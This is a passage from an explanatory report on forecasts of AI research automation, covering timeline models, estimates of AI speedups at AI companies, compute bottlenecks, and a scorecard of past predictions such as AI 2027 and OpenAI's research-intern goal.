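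The date depends on how quickly AI's time horizon doubles. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A four-month project takes roughly 670 working hours, so the horizon would have to double 5.8 more times to reach that length. At three months per doubling, this would happen in the summer of 2027, about a year before the date Chan and colleagues give. At the average rate from 2019 to 2025, it would take until spring 2029. Even then, AI would fail at half of such projects, and the trend comes mostly from tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

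### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published its current model in December 2025. In the model, AI automates coding first and then research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. The model's milestones include Automated Coder (AC), Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). A company has an AC when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. It has a SAR when AI researchers alone would serve it better than the world's best human researchers working without AI. A TED-AI beats leading human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

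The original version used the time horizon to set how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. The forecasters had to guess which horizon would be long enough, and whether each doubling of the horizon would take less time than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticized the model for having 33 parameters, because changing just the one for faster doublings could move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has 8 parameters.

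AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's members. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method they prefer. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. The time until an Automated Coder arrives is then

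$$T=d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{U_{\text{AC}}-1}{U_0-1}\right)$$

where *U*₀ is today's uplift, *U*<sub>AC</sub> is the uplift an Automated Coder would provide, and *d* is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August, 20 for an Automated Coder, and five months per doubling. The quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

The inputs are uncertain enough to move the answer by years. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo regarded 1.04 as something like a lower bound for present uplift, based on METR's second trial, while Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4. The staff surveys also implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months, after a correction for one unusually strong model. With 20 as the target throughout, the formula gives these dates:

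| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | May 2027 |

Another new method uses the leading AI company's annual revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn, then work out the index score that revenue implies. Kokotajlo was struck that the time horizon, coding uplift and revenue methods gave him nearly the same date. But he had chosen the parameters for all three, and the forecasters acknowledge in the update that they may have unconsciously leaned toward their existing views. Brendan Halstead trusted his own version less, and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January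 2030 to 60%.

The next part of the model, after coding, is research taste. A researcher with better taste gets more from the same experiments, and the forecasters estimate that a top researcher gets about four times as much as a median one. They then estimate how quickly AI moves up this human range, using test results to inform the estimate. Early findings from one research-taste test led Eli Lifland to raise his estimate slightly in August. Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal with such estimates in mind.

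### Why the dates moved in November

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the group's forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November 2026. He had also put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. After the assessment, everyone contributing to the update expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

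They used several methods:

| Observed quantity | How it enters the forecast | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Recent pace of AI progress | Research taste keeps improving at this pace | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Exponential trend | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's work at each automation level | Trend extended to full automation | Late 2027 |
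| AI speedup gained per point on the capability index | Linear trend in the growth factor per point | July or December 2027 |
| METR's estimate of the present speedup | Selects among runs of the full model | February 2027 |

For the last of these, Lifland and his co-authors ran their model with many different parameter values and kept only the simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026. In the typical run they kept, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's by September, so little remained to automate. When they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the predicted dates became later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the runs they had kept.

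This filtering relies on runs that were very unlikely under the model. Lifland and colleagues investigated why the model had not predicted the speedup but reached no firm conclusion. The surviving runs may therefore match the 1.7 for the wrong reasons, which would make them a poor guide to the following months. The agreement between methods in the table is also weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the methods use data about the same company, Anthropic.

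The extrapolation of research taste, a simplified version of the full model, gives a date of 2027 even if automation brings no further acceleration, because recent progress has been so fast. Earlier in 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the chance of full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, almost double its author's previous estimate.

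### When does progress feed itself?

Full automation would not guarantee that progress keeps accelerating, because easy ideas run out and each improvement takes more work than the last. Cotra points out that AI's help would have to keep growing just to hold progress at its new, faster rate, because companies aren't hiring people any faster than before.

Forethought, the research group where Davidson now works, proposed a test of whether AI labor would grow fast enough. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson define *r* as the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Better software lets the company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips.

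To double software quality, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes that many times as much new effort as the one before. But the company also has twice as much AI labor to supply it. In the simplest case, the ratio of one doubling time to the last is therefore

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{\frac{1}{r}-1}$$

At *r* = 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much effort as the last, and twice the labor delivers it in 89% of the time. At *r* = 0.8, each needs 2.38 times as much effort and takes 119% of the time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the differences add up as follows:

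| | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 5th doubling | 2.8 months | 4.5 months | 9 months |
| 10th doubling | 1.6 months | 4.5 months | 21 months |
| All ten doublings | 2.4 years | 3.75 years | 9.2 years |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times better, so progress at *r* = 0.8 is still large, but it slows down over time instead of accelerating.

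Chan and colleagues take their values of *r* from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates, based on the history of three subfields of AI research, range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% ranges are wide, and two of the three extend below 1. Using the averages, Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months after full automation. Progress that now takes a year would then take five weeks.

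The 17-month figure depends on more than *r*. The averages imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is surprising because large teams tend to duplicate each other's work. If doubling the researchers only doubled the pace, the same *r* would give 23 months. The calculation also assumes that software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months. With the eight months that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024, the result would be about 30 months, and making both changes would give 41.

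Historical estimates may also overstate *r*, because compute grew quickly throughout the period. Some of the best methods, including the transformer, help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so the same research effort might achieve less if the supply of chips stopped growing. But most estimates ignore improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise *r*. In any case, *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

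### Can labor replace experiments?

The main objection to these forecasts is that research needs chips as well as ideas. A million AI systems doing research could propose and code far more experiments than people do, but they would still have to share the same chips to run them.

Greenblatt's rough formula, in which labor has an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45, shows how much fixed compute could matter. If the historical values of *r* reflect growth in both labor and compute, and compute then stays fixed, doubling AI labor speeds up research by a factor of only 2^0.55, or 1.46. The ratio of each doubling time to the previous one becomes 2^(1/*r* − 0.55). At *r* = 1.2, each doubling then takes 22% longer than the last, instead of 11% less time. Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1.8, and most of the range that Ho and Whitfill found is below that.

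The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, so extra labor can always make up for missing compute, though inefficiently. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same weights, unlimited labor could make research at most 2.2 times faster.

Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The elasticity was about 2.6 when they measured research compute by its total amount, which means labor could easily replace it. It was about zero when they instead measured compute by how many experiments near the size of the leading models it could run, which means extra labor was nearly useless without more compute. Four companies are too few to determine which measure is right.

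The disagreement is therefore about whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at full scale, but researchers can already make some predictions from very small runs, and AI might make better ones. More efficient algorithms alone don't solve the problem. They make each experiment cheaper, but they also let the company train a larger model for the same money, so the experiments may have to grow in proportion.

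Better research taste is a more promising way around the limit, since the best model in TasteVal needed less than half the human expert's compute. But TasteVal's tasks allow 40 hours on one GPU, so they can't show whether the same skill would save compute in experiments thousands of times larger.

Davidson answers the objection by dividing the loop into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labor, the labor adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. METR's assessment made him much more confident in the first stage, provided METR's figures are right. He hardly changed his mind about the second stage, because a shortage of chips could still slow research later. He also thinks some recent progress came from research becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, and that this would strengthen the third stage.

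He argues that anyone who accepts that progress has sped up must now raise their estimate of at least one stage. That doesn't follow if Anthropic also gave its researchers more chips, because those come from outside the loop. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, calculates with Greenblatt's model that twice the usual amount of compute for experiments would alone make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. If that happened at Anthropic and the effect is included in AI's contribution in METR's 80% figure, AI's contribution falls from a factor of 1.7 to about 1.4.

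### How much depends on today's speedup?

A lower estimate of the present speedup delays the forecasts considerably. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's overall pace were only 1.3 times the old one, which would put AI's contribution at a factor of about 1.2. Before that assessment, Todd had also estimated AI's contribution at 1.2 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, and reported that the AI Futures model put rapid takeoff about two years after that point. If AI's contribution was still only 1.2 in November, the same rule would put takeoff in late 2028 instead of early 2027. This comparison is rough because the AI Futures group has revised its model since Todd wrote.

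Tadepalli thinks the true figure is probably low. In his calculations with Greenblatt's model, AI would have to make each researcher about seven times faster to speed up progress by a factor of about 1.6. In the model, this is worth far more than a sevenfold increase in staff, because people working in parallel get in each other's way. A company whose researchers were sped up that much would do better to lose 98% of them, or 91% of its compute for experiments, than to lose its AI models. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would accept either trade.

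The median researcher at OpenAI would give up only 40% of headcount or 30% of compute. Under the same assumptions, that implies an uplift of about 1.3 and an overall speedup of 1.10 to 1.12. But the survey asked researchers to compare the latest models with GPT-5.2, not with having no AI, so it leaves out GPT-5.2's own contribution. Tadepalli accepts that the true uplift is higher than 1.3, though not by much.

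He also objects to the step from automated AI research to superintelligence. METR's evidence concerns AI research, while the AI Futures model treats TED-AI as the next milestone on the same path. Experts in other fields use knowledge that may take a long time to collect, and faster AI research may not speed up that collection much.

*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant of the AI Futures model that separates two kinds of research taste. The first is the ability to tell which small-scale results will hold up in large experiments, which AI can practice because the large experiments supply a score. The second is the ability to tell whether a better score makes an AI model more useful, which is much harder to check. In this variant, TED-AI arrives in June 2027 if both improve as fast as the AI Futures model assumes, but in February 2029 if the second improves at a sixth of that rate.

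## How have predictions about automated AI research turned out?

Several well-known predictions about automated AI research have reached or nearly reached their deadlines. Whether they came true often depends on what counts as "code" or a "researcher", so the table gives two verdicts for each.

| Made | Prediction | Deadline | Generous reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Hundreds of thousands of developers design neural networks with AutoML | 2020–2022 | Half right: many more developers used neural networks | Wrong: few of them designed one |
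| Late 2023 | AI can download and fine-tune a language model by itself (at least even odds) | 2028 | At least two years early | The same |
| March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | June–September 2025 | About right at Anthropic, counting throwaway scripts | 8 to 12 months late at Anthropic, and still wrong for the industry |
| April 2025 | AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast | End of 2026 | Ahead of schedule | Somewhat behind |
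| October 2025 | OpenAI has an intern-level research assistant | September 2026 | Met on time | Unproven |

### AutoML and scarce experts

In May 2017 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that he hoped AutoML (automated machine learning) would make it possible "in three to five years for hundreds of thousands of developers" to design neural networks, which only a few people with PhDs could do at the time. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, suggested in talks that companies might replace machine learning expertise with 100 times as much computation. Google began selling a product called Cloud AutoML in January 2018.

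By 2022 far more developers were using neural networks, but few had designed one. Most downloaded a network that experts had designed and trained, then trained it a little further on their own data. Pichai was roughly right that access would widen, but wrong about how. Dean's suggestion that computation could replace expertise has not held at the leading companies, which now pay top researchers much more than they did in 2017.

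Other forecasts from the period are too vague to score. The consulting firm Gartner predicted in January 2017 that more than 40% of data science tasks would be automated by 2020. Without a list of tasks and a way to weight them, almost any outcome could count as a success.

### What researchers expected for their own work

AI researchers expected their own work to be automated late. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Respondents typically forecast that AI would be able to drive trucks by 2027 and work as a surgeon by 2053, and they expected the automation of AI researchers to come later than either.

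Grace's team surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Their combined forecast gave at least even odds that by 2028 an AI system could download a large language model and fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose) without help. By spring 2026, Anthropic's agents were routinely training language models in their weak-to-strong project.

The long-range answers depended heavily on the question. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate was 2047 for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for when every occupation could be fully automated. These questions are so similar that the 69-year gap suggests respondents had no settled view. The 2047 estimate was also 13 years earlier than the one in the previous year's survey.

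In 2024, David Owen interviewed eight researchers for Epoch AI. They expected engineering work such as coding and debugging to drive automation over the following five years, but disagreed about how far it would go. They were right about which work would be automated first, since agents now do most of the coding at the leading laboratories and very little of the high-level planning.

### Ninety percent of the code

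Dario Amodei's forecast had a much earlier deadline. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He also said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions.

He didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant the whole industry, the forecast clearly failed. Six months later, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* compared it with the share of code written by AI at Google (more than 25%) and Microsoft (20% to 30%). The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, which gave the forecast an F and estimated that AI wrote 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but its estimate agrees with the companies'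 figures.

Redwood Research checked the more charitable interpretation, that Amodei's prediction was only about Anthropic. In October 2025, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within the company. When Benioff asked whether AI was writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said this was true of many teams, but "not uniformly". Redwood Research concluded that only a minority of teams had reached 90% and that AI wrote about half of merged code on average. It also objected that Amodei had not clearly corrected his first statement, which journalists then repeated.

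Anthropic reached the mark in 2026. Claude's share of merged lines was just over 80% in May, 14 months after the forecast, and in September the company reported that Claude made more than 90% of code contributions. If both figures count roughly the same thing, reaching the mark took three to four times as long as the four and a half months that Redwood Research used as the forecast's midpoint. Redwood Research's own estimate of 9 to 15 months was much closer. Excluding lines that other software generated might move the date to May or a little earlier.

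The second part of the forecast was that AI would be writing essentially all code by March 2026. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), by a commentator who had saved the quotation expecting to laugh at it, conceded that AI was probably writing at least 90% of all new code by then. He gave no data, and the share at Google that spring was 75%.

In January 2026 Amodei made a bolder forecast, saying AI might be six to twelve months from handling most or all of software engineering from start to finish, according to Fortune (2026). That requires much more than writing lines of code. In October, OpenAI's agents working without help still failed at more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The forecast's deadline is January 2027, and meeting it would take a very sudden change.

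### OpenAI's research intern

On a livestream in October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, was firmer, saying OpenAI expected to meet these dates.

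OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had met the first goal "according to our measurements". The company set the goal, wrote the definition and measured the result itself. The definition includes no minimum success rate.

It would be unfair to require the system to work without help, because human interns need help too. But the definition would allow an intern who finishes a three-day project only one time in ten, which is not much use. Agents did badly in the closest outside tests, such as InnovationEval, though those tests required original ideas or good judgment, and OpenAI had promised only well-defined work under human direction. eWeek describes the result as a layer of agents carrying out bounded tasks that people have chosen, which seems to fit what OpenAI has demonstrated.

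OpenAI now describes its goal for March 2028 as an automated researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment "under human supervision". A system that needs a lot of supervision might meet this description but not Altman's "legitimate AI researcher". The date seemed ambitious when Altman announced it, but it now looks cautious next to the AI Futures Project's forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

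### AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how a fictional company might automate its research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later, so a delay of a year or two would count against the scenario more than against their beliefs.

The AI Futures Project graded its 2025 predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and estimated that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. The AI 2027 scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of SWE-bench's bug-fixing tasks, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about \$20 billion, slightly above the predicted \$18 billion.

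The 65% is an average by category, which the group used because 7 of its 15 predictions were about compute. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Progress on time horizons was at 66% of the pace on the group's original graph, which contained an error, and at 104% of the pace on a corrected curve. By August 2026 the group put the overall pace at 70% to 90%.

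The scenario predicted that AI would speed up research, with better methods arriving 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year. In February the group judged that the actual speedup was behind this schedule. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that it was five months ahead.

METR's figures imply that AI made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is a higher bar than 1.9 for better methods alone. If better methods account for half to two thirds of progress, the scenario's 1.9 corresponds to an overall speedup of only 1.45 to 1.6:

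| Estimate of AI's effect on overall progress | Factor | Compared with the scenario's 1.45–1.6 for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's central figures | 1.7 | Ahead |
| The same, after Tadepalli's adjustment for extra research compute | 1.4 | Slightly behind |
| METR's low case | 1.2 | Well behind |

In July, Kwa estimated an uplift of 2.5 for each researcher. By Greenblatt's formula, with compute held fixed, that makes better methods arrive about 1.7 times as fast. This speedup falls between the scenario's values for early and late 2026, so on this evidence AI's effect was on schedule.

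The scenario looks worse on coding ability. On a path consistent with it, AI would complete tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% time horizon of 71 hours in mid-2026. A model's 80% horizon is usually a fifth of its 50% horizon or less, so Sol's would be 14 hours at most, about three doublings short of 120. METR doesn't consider the 71-hour estimate robust, so the gap could be much smaller or larger.

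FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the original timelines, had expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later, one of its forecasters wrote that the scenario had felt farfetched at first but that many of its specific predictions now seemed "scarily close" to reality.

### Does the effect on research lag behind capability?

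Many observers have concluded that AI gains abilities roughly when predicted but has practical effects later than predicted. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that models are becoming more impressive at the rate predicted by people with short timelines, but more useful at the rate predicted by those with long timelines.

Results from 2025 mostly support him. METR's trial found a slowdown where experts had expected a large time saving. A survey of 421 forecasters, which Epoch AI analyzed with two other groups, found fairly accurate predictions for benchmarks related to AI research:

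| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | \$16 billion | \$30.4 billion |

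The last row is a counterexample. Revenue is a measure of usefulness, and these forecasters underestimated it by almost half, even though most of them expected AI to match people at every task by 2040. But customers can find AI very useful, and pay for it, without it speeding up AI research.

*AI 2027* also fits the pattern less well than it did in February. By November, the main estimate of AI's effect on research was ahead of the scenario, while the time horizon appeared to be behind it. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. AutoML doesn't fit the pattern, because the predicted ability never became important and developers got access to neural networks another way.

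Part of the apparent lag came from a mistake about the starting point. The AI Futures Project explains that it published *AI 2027* before METR's trial and assumed too much uplift in early 2025. Its estimate of uplift in late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the start of the year. Uplift had grown considerably, but from a lower level than it had assumed. Forecasters can look up current benchmark scores but must guess current uplift, and any error in that guess carries over into their forecasts for later years.

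There may also be a real lag that shrinks as automation spreads. Faster coding alone can speed up research only so much, because the other steps still take as long as before (Amdahl's law). The speedup grows once AI also takes over monitoring, debugging and parts of the design work, as it did at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. That would explain why forecasts of the speedup looked too high in 2025 and about right, or too low, a year later. But this explanation relies heavily on METR's figures for a single company.

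Accuracy on these short-range forecasts is also weak evidence of who is right about the long run. In the survey, people who expected AI to match humans at every task by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. A harder test of *AI 2027* will come in January 2027, when the scenario has AI tripling the pace at which its fictional company finds better methods.
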